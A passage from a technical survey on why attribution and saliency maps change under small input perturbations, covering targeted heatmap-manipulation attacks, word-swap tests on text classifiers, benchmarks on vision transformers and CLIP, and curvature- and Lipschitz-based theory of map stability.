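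The figure of 30% makes random noise look more damaging than it was. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues measured how far each map's centre of mass moved, and found that this measure agreed best with how different the maps looked. By this measure, random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only small pockets within them. This fits the later finding by Kamath and colleagues that most of the overlap lost under random noise is recovered if top pixels may move by a few positions. A clinician comparing the heatmaps from before and after the noise would probably see the same region marked in both, whereas the centre attack moved the marked region.

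Maps for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder to change than maps for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their view that inputs with more dimensions are more fragile. But the two experiments differed in more than input size. For CIFAR-10 they used a different network, which they had trained themselves and which had an accuracy of 73%. They also counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top pixels by chance, compared with about 2% on ImageNet.

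### Steering the map to a chosen target

In one demonstration of the targeted attack, SqueezeNet still classified a photograph as a trailer truck while the map shifted to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues gave no averages for this attack because someone has to pick a sensible target region for each image. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, avoided this problem by picking two ImageNet photographs at random and perturbing one until its map looked the same as the other's. In their best-known example, the target is a picture of a sentence stating that the explanation has been manipulated, and the sentence is legible in the heatmap.

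If $\Phi_t$ is the target map and $g(x)$ is the network's full list of outputs, the attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|\Phi(x')-\Phi_t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The formula does not limit the size of the perturbation. Instead, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the perturbed images with the originals afterwards and found them very similar, with changes that a person could hardly see.

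They attacked 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and two variants of the backward pass (guided backpropagation and pattern attribution). All six gave maps that closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median distance between the vectors of class probabilities before and after the attack was about 0.001. The attack worked about as well on three other convolutional networks and also succeeded on CIFAR-10.

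This targeted attack provides stronger evidence than an untargeted one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the new map differs from the old one, which can happen because the map breaks up into scattered pixels or because the measure exaggerates small shifts. Neither can explain a map that closely matches the map of an unrelated photograph. The targeted attack is also more dangerous in practice, because a user may distrust a scattered map but has no such visible reason to doubt a coherent map in the wrong place. It also controls the output more strictly than the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which required only that the predicted class stay the same.

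In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment, the attacker needs access to the network's gradients and takes 500 to 1,500 steps per image. Ordinary noise is extremely unlikely to produce such a perturbation, so the experiment shows what an adversary can do, not how maps behave in normal use. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to the curvature of the network's output and propose smoothing the maps as a defence.

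### Swapping words in text

The smallest natural change to a text usually affects a whole word, so text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. Attacks on attribution maps for text therefore replace words with near-synonyms and keep only the versions to which the model still assigns the original label.

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with the words that mattered most to the prediction, tried up to 50 near-synonyms for each, and kept the version whose map differed most from the original. One of their datasets, SST-2, consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. On SST-2, with at most 10% of the words replaced, the average rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps was 0.65 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.64 for RoBERTa,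 a version with more extensive pre-training.

When Sinha and colleagues picked a label-preserving version at random, the correlation still fell to 0.80 for DistilBERT and 0.81 for RoBERTa, so more than half of the drop came from replacing words at all rather than from the search. Results for LIME were similar. The maps of an adversarially trained BERT were no more stable, with a correlation of 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, but the study has no ordinary BERT to compare it with.

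DistilBERT classified "a sometimes tedious film" as negative with a confidence of 0.98. After three word swaps the text read "a occasionally exasperating flick", which the model still classified as negative, but with a confidence of only 0.57. The map changed too. The drop in confidence may explain part of such changes, but not all of them, because RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four swaps and its maps changed about as much as DistilBERT's.

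Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (2022), replaced one to three words in each of 500 sampled texts that the model had classified correctly. They chose the substitutes that changed the map most without changing the label. The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2 with one word replaced. For the first column of results they tried the most influential words first, and for the second they tried words in random order.

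| Attribution method | Rank correlation, influential words first | Rank correlation, random order | Top five words kept, influential words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 3.45 |
| Leaving out one word at a time | 0.64 | 0.76 | 3.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.65 | 2.92 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.62 | 2.83 |

For the least stable methods, changing one word pushed about two of the five most important words out of the top five. On IMDB film reviews, the correlations were higher, between 0.79 and 0.92, perhaps because one word is a smaller part of a longer text. LIME was the most stable method here, although it had been the least stable in the 2018 experiments on digits. On text, LIME scores individual words rather than patches of pixels, so it cannot switch a whole patch on or off.

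The texts may also have changed in meaning. Four postgraduates rated how similar they were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.72 to 2.82 after one swap, but only 2.12 to 2.41 after three. Yang and colleagues illustrate their substitution procedure by replacing "writer" with "poet". A model could reasonably treat those two words differently, and a faithful map would then have to change.

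### Newer models and medical data

The effect persists in newer kinds of models, but its size depends heavily on the network and the attribution method. The broadest recent evidence comes from Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026). *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 attribution methods on eight image networks using 1,000 photographs. One network was the convolutional ResNet-50. Most of the others were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different patches. ViT-B/16 uses the original design, in which every patch can attend to every other, while Swin-B restricts attention to local windows.

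They measured max-sensitivity, where lower values mean more stable maps. The table shows the average max-sensitivity of some of the methods on these three networks. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible.

| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
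| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Gradient maps were less stable on the other seven networks than on ResNet-50, though the difference was very small on two of them. Maps from both versions of Grad-CAM were about as stable on Swin-B as on ResNet-50, so transformers do not always have unstable maps.

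The value of 17.18 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives, comes mostly from a few extreme images. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the mean was 18.1 but the median was 2.0, and the worst image scored 523. Grad-CAM had a median of at most 0.9 on every network in the repeat. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to a step in the Grad-CAM++ formula that divides by a number that can be close to zero. If they are right, much of this instability comes from the attribution method.

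The benchmark used only three random perturbations per image, so it probably understates the worst case. Its most stable maps were also not very informative. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, had the lowest score of all at 0.09. But its maps were nearly flat, and their highest point fell inside a box around the object 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. RISE maps were also very diffuse.

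Targeted attacks also work on vision-language models, although the evidence is less dramatic. Babadi and Karimipour (*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, 2026) attacked CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Its heatmap shows how closely each patch matches a description, so it is not a gradient map. In one example, the attack moved the heatmap to a different part of the picture while CLIP still predicted "bench". On ImageNet, the Jaccard index for the top patches was between 0.45 and 0.55 across three versions of CLIP, and no class probability changed by more than 0.004.

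A Jaccard index of 0.5 means that the two maps still share two-thirds of their top patches, so the attack changed the map only partly. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the index was between 0.73 and 0.87, so the effect was weak. The probabilities also don't reflect all of the change inside the model. For two versions of CLIP on ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the internal representations of the original and perturbed images was only about 0.81.

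For language models, the usual test is to paraphrase the text or add something irrelevant. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) used SHAP maps for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Paraphrasing lowered its stability score in all 12 comparisons, by 9% to 23%. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under paraphrasing, the average rank correlation was 0.69, but 86% of the top five tokens stayed the same, so most of the reordering seems to have happened among less important tokens.

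*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) appended a single token to each prompt and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. With only ten prompts per model, the differences between the models mean little, and all three are now several generations old. Judging by the flip rates given earlier for BERT and Qwen, maps for larger generative models may be more stable, but these studies use tests too different to confirm this.

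Evidence from medicine is less direct. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanation methods in medical imaging, found that maps from LRP and guided backpropagation changed by more than 40% under minor perturbations. That figure depends on how the distance between maps is measured, so it is hard to know what the change would look like to a radiologist. Only 8% of the studies in the review had people assess the explanations. Babadi and Karimipour motivate their attack with a chest X-ray, but they tested it on everyday photographs.

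In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) included map stability in their tests of a skin-lesion classifier. They point out that a map can stay within the lesion and still vary greatly with the lighting or the camera. They treat stability only as descriptive evidence and do not use it to decide which cases to refer to a specialist.

Some medical maps remain fairly stable even under heavy noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested two models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It added white noise as strong as the signal, then about three times as strong, and examined only the recordings that the models still classified correctly. On one task the maps kept their focus at the back of the head, and on another they became more diffuse but stayed centred on the same area. These maps are averages over all the recordings in a class, and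 averaging can hide large changes in individual maps, such as the one a doctor would read for a single patient.

### A changed map and a wrong map

These stability tests all compare one map with another, not with what the model computes. After a successful attack, the original map could be right, or the new one, or both, as with the two gradient maps of the product model $x_1x_2$.

Keeping the label fixed does not resolve this, because the output probabilities can still change, as Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) note in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. Dombrowski and colleagues come closest to ruling out such changes by holding all the outputs nearly constant. But a gradient map describes how the output would respond to a further change in the input, and that response can differ between two images with identical outputs.

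Showing that a map is wrong requires testing its faithfulness at the input it explains. Nishankar and colleagues included such a test in their benchmark, hiding random sets of pixels and checking whether the total score of the hidden pixels predicted the change in the output. The correlation was close to zero for every method on every network (−0.07 to 0.09), and they found no statistically significant difference between the methods. The test therefore could not show whether the stable maps were more accurate than the unstable ones.

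## Why a map can change when the prediction does not

Dombrowski and colleagues made a network's maps match those of unrelated photographs while keeping its outputs almost constant. This is possible because the output and the gradient map depend on different properties of the model. When the input changes slightly, the model's slope determines how much the output changes. The gradient map records that slope, so the map's change depends on how fast the slope itself changes. The slope can change quickly even in a direction where it is nearly zero.

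### Slope and curvature

If the model is smooth and the perturbation $\delta$ is small, a Taylor expansion gives both changes:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient score of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ increases. Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation on the right, which does not contain the gradient, to explain why their attacks succeed. If a perturbation is at right angles to the gradient, the gradient contributes nothing to the change in the output, but $H\delta$ can still be large.

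The product model $x_1x_2$ illustrates both formulas. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and the step from $(0.9,\,1.1)$ to $(1.1,\,0.9)$ is $\delta=(0.2,\,-0.2)$. Multiplying the Hessian by $\delta$ gives $(-0.2,\,0.2)$, which is exactly the change in the gradient map. For the output, the slope term is 0.04 and the curvature term is −0.04, so the output does not change.

The map can change by far more than the output. For example, the output of the one-input model $f(x)=0.01\sin(1000x)$ never varies by more than 0.02, but its derivative, $10\cos(1000x)$, goes from 10 to −10 when $x$ moves by about 0.003. Adding this function to a classifier's logit would rarely affect a prediction, but it could reverse the sign of a gradient score.

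### Why one unit is not enough

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map never changes. The simplest model that Ghorbani and colleagues consider vulnerable is a single unit, $f(x)=g(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a nonlinear function. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top$. The relative change in the score of feature $i$ is therefore

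$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i}=\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta .$$

Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker maximizes $w^\top\delta$ by moving every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $\epsilon(|w_1|+\dots+|w_d|)$. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the Euclidean length of $w$ stays about the same as the number of features grows, because training usually penalizes large weights. The sum of the absolute weights can still grow. If $w$ has length 1 and all its entries have the same absolute value, $1/\sqrt d$, that sum is $\sqrt d$. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 color values, and 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528. The same limit per feature therefore allows a relative change about seven times as large in the photograph.

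Random noise gains nothing from the extra dimensions, since most of the terms in $w^\top\delta$ cancel and the typical total stays at about $\epsilon$.

The one-unit model does not fully explain the attacks, however. The perturbation that changes its gradient most also changes its output most, as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge, whereas their attacks left the predicted class unchanged. The relative change is also the same for every feature, so the whole map gets brighter or dimmer but keeps its pattern. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total score, which makes the one-unit model's map proportional to the absolute weights and identical at every input where $g'$ is not zero. The example shows how input dimension can affect the size of a gradient, but not why the highlighted region moves.

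For the ranking of the features to change, a model needs at least two units with different weights. If $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,g(w_j^\top x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,g'(w_j^\top x)\,w_j ,$$

a mixture of the units' weights in proportions that depend on the input. Ghorbani and colleagues analyze the case where the weight vectors are at right angles to one another. The perturbation that changes the map most then lies along the weights of a single unit, the one with the largest value of $|v_k\,g''(w_k^\top x)|\,\|w_k\|^2$. The perturbation that changes the output most lies along the gradient, which mixes all the units. An attacker can therefore follow one direction without moving far in the other.

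Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between these two directions in a trained network, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that they can be orthogonal. Two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal too, so the result mainly indicates that the two measured directions are not strongly linked.

### A model that returns the larger of two inputs

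The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ is about the simplest model in which the ranking flips. Its output is 1.00 at both $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$. At the first input, a slight increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a slight increase in $x_2$ does not change it, so the gradient map is $(1,0)$. At the second input, the map is $(0,1)$. The distance between the maps is $\sqrt2$, which is 100 times the distance of $0.01\sqrt2$ between the inputs.

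The Hessian is zero on both sides of the line $x_1=x_2$, so $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient, which changes only by a jump at the line itself. The gradient of a network of rectified linear units jumps in the same way at the borders between the network's pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar picture, in which a small step across a transition turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

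Averaging gradients along a path does not make the map stable here. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero follows the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1.00,\,0.99)$. Feature $x_1$ is larger all along this path, so every gradient is $(1,0)$ and the map is $(1.00,\,0)$. On the path to the other input, $x_2$ is larger, so the map is $(0,\,1.00)$.

Shapley values with a baseline of zero behave differently. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.00 and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 0.99 and $x_1$ then adds 0.01. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.505 for $x_1$ and 0.495 for $x_2$.

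| Attribution method | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in map divided by change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 100 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |
| Occlusion with zeros | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 |

All four methods reverse the order of the two features, so in every row the rank correlation is −1 and the overlap of the single most important feature is 0. By the measure in the last column, Shapley values and occlusion are a hundred times more stable than the other two methods. Occlusion loses this advantage when its maps are scaled to unit length, because they become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the same as the gradient maps. The Shapley map's advantage is real, since a reader who sees 0.505 and 0.495 will understand that the features matter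 about equally, but a test based only on ranks cannot detect it.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, builds the same function from a few rectified linear units and compares three methods on it. Gradient scores jump at the line $x_1=x_2$, while scores from a version of LRP change smoothly. With the LRP rule for non-negative inputs, the scores equal the Shapley values in the table. The tutorial also compares the methods on a handwritten 2 as it moves across an image. The network's output varied relatively little, the gradient scores varied strongly, and only the LRP scores were reasonably continuous. However, the test used one digit and a fairly large movement, and the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues succeeded against LRP maps.

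LRP also depends on how the network computes the function. For non-negative inputs, $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2)$ also equals the larger of the two. For a network that computes it this way, the same LRP rule gives the maps $(0.01,\,0.99)$ and $(0,\,1.00)$. These are as close as the Shapley maps, but at the first input nearly all the credit goes to the smaller feature.

### Rounding off the kink

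Replacing the kink with a softplus makes the link between curvature and stability exact. The smoothed model is

$$f_\beta(x)=x_2+\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta(x_1-x_2)}\big),$$

where a larger sharpness $\beta$ brings it closer to the true maximum. Its gradient is $(s,\,1-s)$ with $s=1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$, and its Hessian is

$$H=\beta\,s(1-s)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches a step the most, by a factor of $2\beta s(1-s)$, when one feature rises and the other falls by the same amount. Since $s(1-s)$ is at most ¼, which it reaches at the tie, the local Lipschitz ratio of the gradient map is at most $\beta/2$.

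| Sharpness $\beta$ | Output at both inputs | Gradient map at (1.00, 0.99) | Ratio between the two inputs | Upper limit $\beta/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.064 | (0.525, 0.475) | 5.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.003 | (0.731, 0.269) | 46 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | (1.000, 0.000) | 100 | 500 |
| True maximum | 1.000 | (1, 0) | 100 | none |

The outputs of the models in the lower three rows differ by at most 0.007 at any input, so only a precise test could tell them apart by their predictions. At the tie, however, the limit on how fast their maps can change ranges from 50 to infinity. Accuracy on a test set is therefore almost useless for judging the stability of gradient maps. Dombrowski and colleagues defend against manipulation by lowering $\beta$.

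Curvature limits Integrated Gradients too, although less directly. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that its scores may have no finite Lipschitz constant when the model contains rectified linear units or maximum functions. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance moved, and no partial derivative is larger than $M$, then the score of feature $i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

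$$M+\tfrac12\,R_i\,K,$$

where $R_i$ is the width of the feature's range. The term $M$ is there because the score multiplies the average gradient by $x_i-x'_i$, which changes with the input. The factor ½ comes from the path. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves a point halfway along the path by only $\delta/2$ and leaves the baseline where it is, so on average the points move half as far as the input.

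For the smoothed model with $\beta=100$ and features between 0 and 1, the limit is $1+50/2=26$. Between the two inputs, the Integrated Gradients score of $x_1$ falls from 0.620 to 0.376, a change of 17 times the distance between them. The gradient score falls from 0.731 to 0.269, a change of 33 times the distance. Integrated Gradients is about twice as stable in this case, which is consistent with experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, where it was the hardest of three methods to attack. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a single unit, the curvature of the nonlinear function and the size of the weights control the stability of both methods, and that the distance to the baseline also matters for Integrated Gradients.

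In a deep network, the curvature depends on the weights of every layer. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues bound the max-sensitivity of gradient maps for softplus networks by the radius times a product with one factor, $\|W_i\|^2/4$, for each layer's weight matrix $W_i$. Ghorbani and colleagues derive the same kind of product, which they call suggestive rather than conclusive. The product bound holds for one layer but fails for two. Two softplus units in a row with weights of 1 compute $\log(2+e^x)$, whose second derivative reaches ¼, while the product gives only 1/16. The error is treating the Lipschitz constant of a product of functions as the product of their constants. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the whole network, which gives a sum with a term for each layer.

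### How fast the gradient turns

The Hessian describes changes in both the gradient's length and its direction. Only a change in direction affects the relative importance of the features. To isolate it, Dombrowski and colleagues divide the gradient by its length, which gives $n(x)=\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, and study how $n$ varies over the surface of equal output, the set of all inputs for which $f$ has the same value. With two features, this surface is a contour line.

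The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns as fast as the surface bends. The principal curvatures measure this bending, one for each of $d-1$ perpendicular directions within the surface. At each point, a contour line has only one curvature, the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the line there.

Let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output, and let $d_g(p,p_0)$ be the length of the shortest route between them that stays on the surface. Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues is

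$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. In words, the change in the normalized gradient map is at most the sharpest bend in the surface times the distance travelled along it. The theorem applies to softplus networks with sharpness $\beta$. It also requires that the nearby part of the surface be connected and that the gradient never be shorter than some positive length.

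To prove this result, Dombrowski and colleagues first bound the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant. The curvature of the surface in a given direction is the Hessian in that direction divided by the length of the gradient, so a bound on the Hessian and a minimum length for the gradient limit the curvature. Each small step along the route can then turn the gradient by at most the largest curvature times the length of the step, and adding up these bounds gives the result.

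The theorem gives the right answer for both toy models. For a single unit $g(w^\top x)$, the surfaces of equal output are planes perpendicular to $w$. They have zero curvature, so the normalized map cannot change. For the model that outputs the larger of two inputs, the contour for an output of 1 has a right-angled corner at $(1,1)$, where the curvature is infinite. The inputs $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$ are on either side of this corner. In the smoothed model, the corner becomes a curve with a smallest radius of $\sqrt2/\beta$, which is 0.014 for $\beta=100$.

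Where the logit has levelled off, the gradient is short. Even a modest Hessian can then turn it quickly, because the change in direction depends on the Hessian divided by the gradient's length. The saturation that makes gradient scores misleadingly small can therefore also make their ranking unstable.

Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a route along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between its ends. Two images that look identical may be far apart along the surface, and the theorem then allows their maps to differ greatly. But the theorem gives only an upper bound. A sharp bend in one direction doesn't affect a perturbation in another, so high curvature makes a large change possible without making it likely. The theorem covers only the gradient map, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods such as LRP.

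### Methods that remove features

Shapley values, occlusion and RISE compare the model's outputs with different features removed, without using the gradient, so their scores can change only as fast as those outputs do. In a network of rectified linear units, the output is continuous even where the gradient jumps, which is why the Shapley map of the two-input model barely changed.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turn this into a general bound. A model has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If removing a feature means replacing it with a fixed value, or averaging over values drawn from the whole dataset, the output with some features removed has the same constant. A Shapley score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs. When the input moves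 by $\delta$, each of the two moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the score moves by at most $2L\|\delta\|$. Combining all $d$ scores gives

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\|\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

The same bound holds for occlusion of single features. For RISE it is half as large, because a RISE score averages outputs instead of differences between outputs. The function that returns the larger of its two inputs has $L=1$ and $d=2$, so the bound for its Shapley map is 2.83, while the measured ratio is 1. The ratio for its gradient map has no bound.

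Another way to remove a feature is to average over the values plausible given the remaining features. This can be less stable, because a slight change in a remaining feature may change both the model's output and the distribution of replacement values. Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ measures how fast that distribution changes. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. For two normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives $M=1.5$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $M=5.0$ at 0.99. A removal rule that avoids unrealistic inputs can therefore make the map depend strongly on small changes in correlated features, even if the model is very smooth.

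These limits are usually far above the actual changes. The factor $2\sqrt d$ is 56 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and $L$ has to account for the model's steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs that never arise. In a test with two identical features, the bound for the conditional rule was infinite, while the measured changes in the map were finite. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases.

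Lin and colleagues also tested whether lowering the Lipschitz constant $L$ stabilizes the maps in practice. They trained networks on wine-quality records, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and so tends to reduce $L$. Shapley maps changed less under random perturbations when the penalty was stronger. Correlations, which do not depend on scale, showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the maps did not change less only because smaller weights shrank all the scores. Accuracy stayed about the same on the first three datasets, but strong penalties reduced it on the ImageNet subset. The experiment does not show that $L$ was the only cause, because smaller weights limit a network's curvature as well as its slope.

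### Smoothness for most pairs of inputs

A single constant for the whole input space describes a classifier badly if it is smooth nearly everywhere and steep in a few places. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use probabilities instead. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two random data points no more than $r$ apart,

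$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\,\big]\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Their measure of map stability, astuteness, is the probability that the maps of two such points differ by at most $\lambda\|x-x'\|$. For Shapley values with $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, they show that astuteness is at least $1-\beta$. Here $\beta$ is a probability, not the sharpness of a softplus; it is at least $\alpha$, and close to $\alpha$ under certain conditions on the data. For methods that remove one feature at a time, the lower bound is $1-\alpha$. For RISE, they could prove a bound only when the Lipschitz condition holds for every pair within the radius.

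The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflects a problem with this approach, which is that a model can be smooth on real data but erratic on inputs with features removed, and Shapley values depend on both. For example, a classifier that gave the same output for every real record but varied wildly once a feature was set to zero would have very unstable Shapley maps. Khan and colleagues state that methods which remove one feature at a time need no extra assumption, but these methods also run the model on altered inputs, so the same problem seems to apply. The bounds of Lin and colleagues avoid it because their constant covers all possible inputs.

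Khan and colleagues checked their lower bounds for astuteness on seven datasets, with four classifiers and three attribution methods. Measured astuteness was above the bound in all 84 combinations, but the average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound was often uninformative. They counted two points as similar if they were no further apart than the median distance between training points. About half of all pairs meet that condition, so it allows much larger differences than the tiny perturbations used in attacks.

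In a more direct test, they trained the same four-layer network with no limit, a weak limit or a strong limit on the Lipschitz constant of each layer. Maps from all three attribution methods were more stable when the limit was stronger. RISE was consistently less stable than SHAP and CXPlain, a method that removes one feature at a time, even though the theoretical bound on how much its maps can change is half theirs. Bounds of this kind show which property of the model affects stability, but they can't be used to rank the methods.

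A smooth model does not guarantee stable explanations from every method that alters inputs. Khan and colleagues give the example of LIME for tabular data, which can sort each feature's values into bins before it fits its linear model. Records in the same bins get the same explanation, but two almost identical records on opposite sides of a bin's edge may get completely different ones, however smooth the classifier is. The bounds for Shapley values assume exact scores, and estimating the scores from random samples adds variation unrelated to $L$.

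### Which property of the model matters

Steepness and curvature are independent, so no attribution method is the most stable for every model. The function $100x_1+x_2$ is steep but has no curvature, and it gives the opposite result from the function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient map is $(100,\,1)$ everywhere, while its Shapley values with a zero baseline are $(100x_1,\,x_2)$ and can change by up to 100 times as much as the input.

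| Attribution method | What limits the change in the map | Ratio for the larger of two inputs | Largest ratio for $100x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Curvature | 100 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Curvature along the path, and steepness | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley values and occlusion, fixed replacement values | Steepness | 1 | 100 |

This may be part of why the early studies disagreed about whether gradient methods or methods based on altered inputs are more stable.

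Attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of its input, depend on neither property in a simple way. A standard attention layer uses a softmax, so its weights add up to 1. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) relate the stability of these weights to their entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. A layer's weights can change less when the lowest entropy it can reach is higher. They argue that reducing a model's curvature therefore often fails to stabilize attention maps, even where it stabilizes gradient maps. Their result limits the largest change that any input could cause, regardless of the size of the perturbation. A layer that can produce only nearly equal weights is very stable in this sense, but its maps are uninformative. The nearly flat attention-rollout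 maps in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues had this kind of stability.

A constant output does not guarantee a stable map for the removal methods either. The function $100x_1+x_2$ has the same output, 101, at $(1,1)$ and $(0.99,\,2)$, but its Shapley values change from $(100,\,1)$ to $(99,\,2)$. Their total must stay the same, but how it is divided between the inputs can change. A small Lipschitz constant is a stronger condition because it limits how much each Shapley value can change, but it does not limit how fast a gradient can change direction.

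The Lipschitz constants of a model and of its gradient are both hard to obtain for real networks. Myana and colleagues, whose variant of Integrated Gradients depends on these constants, describe them as generally intractable for deep networks.

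## Whether the method or the model is responsible for an unstable map

When a stability test finds that a map changed, people often conclude that the attribution method is unreliable. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The two inputs are nearly the same, and the model gives them the same prediction.
2. When two inputs and their predictions are nearly the same, the model computes the predictions in nearly the same way.
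3. A faithful method produces nearly the same map whenever the model computes in nearly the same way.
4. The two maps are very different.

If all four claims are true, the method is unfaithful for at least one of the two inputs. A tester can measure how similar the inputs, the predictions and the maps are, and the claim about faithful methods is close to the definition of faithfulness. The remaining claim is that similar inputs and predictions imply similar computation. Most stability tests assume this without stating it, and a stability score does not check it.

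In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state what they call the Prediction Assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. They describe the robustness test of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola as a direct consequence. They were setting out an assumption that other researchers take for granted, and they left whether it is true to later work.

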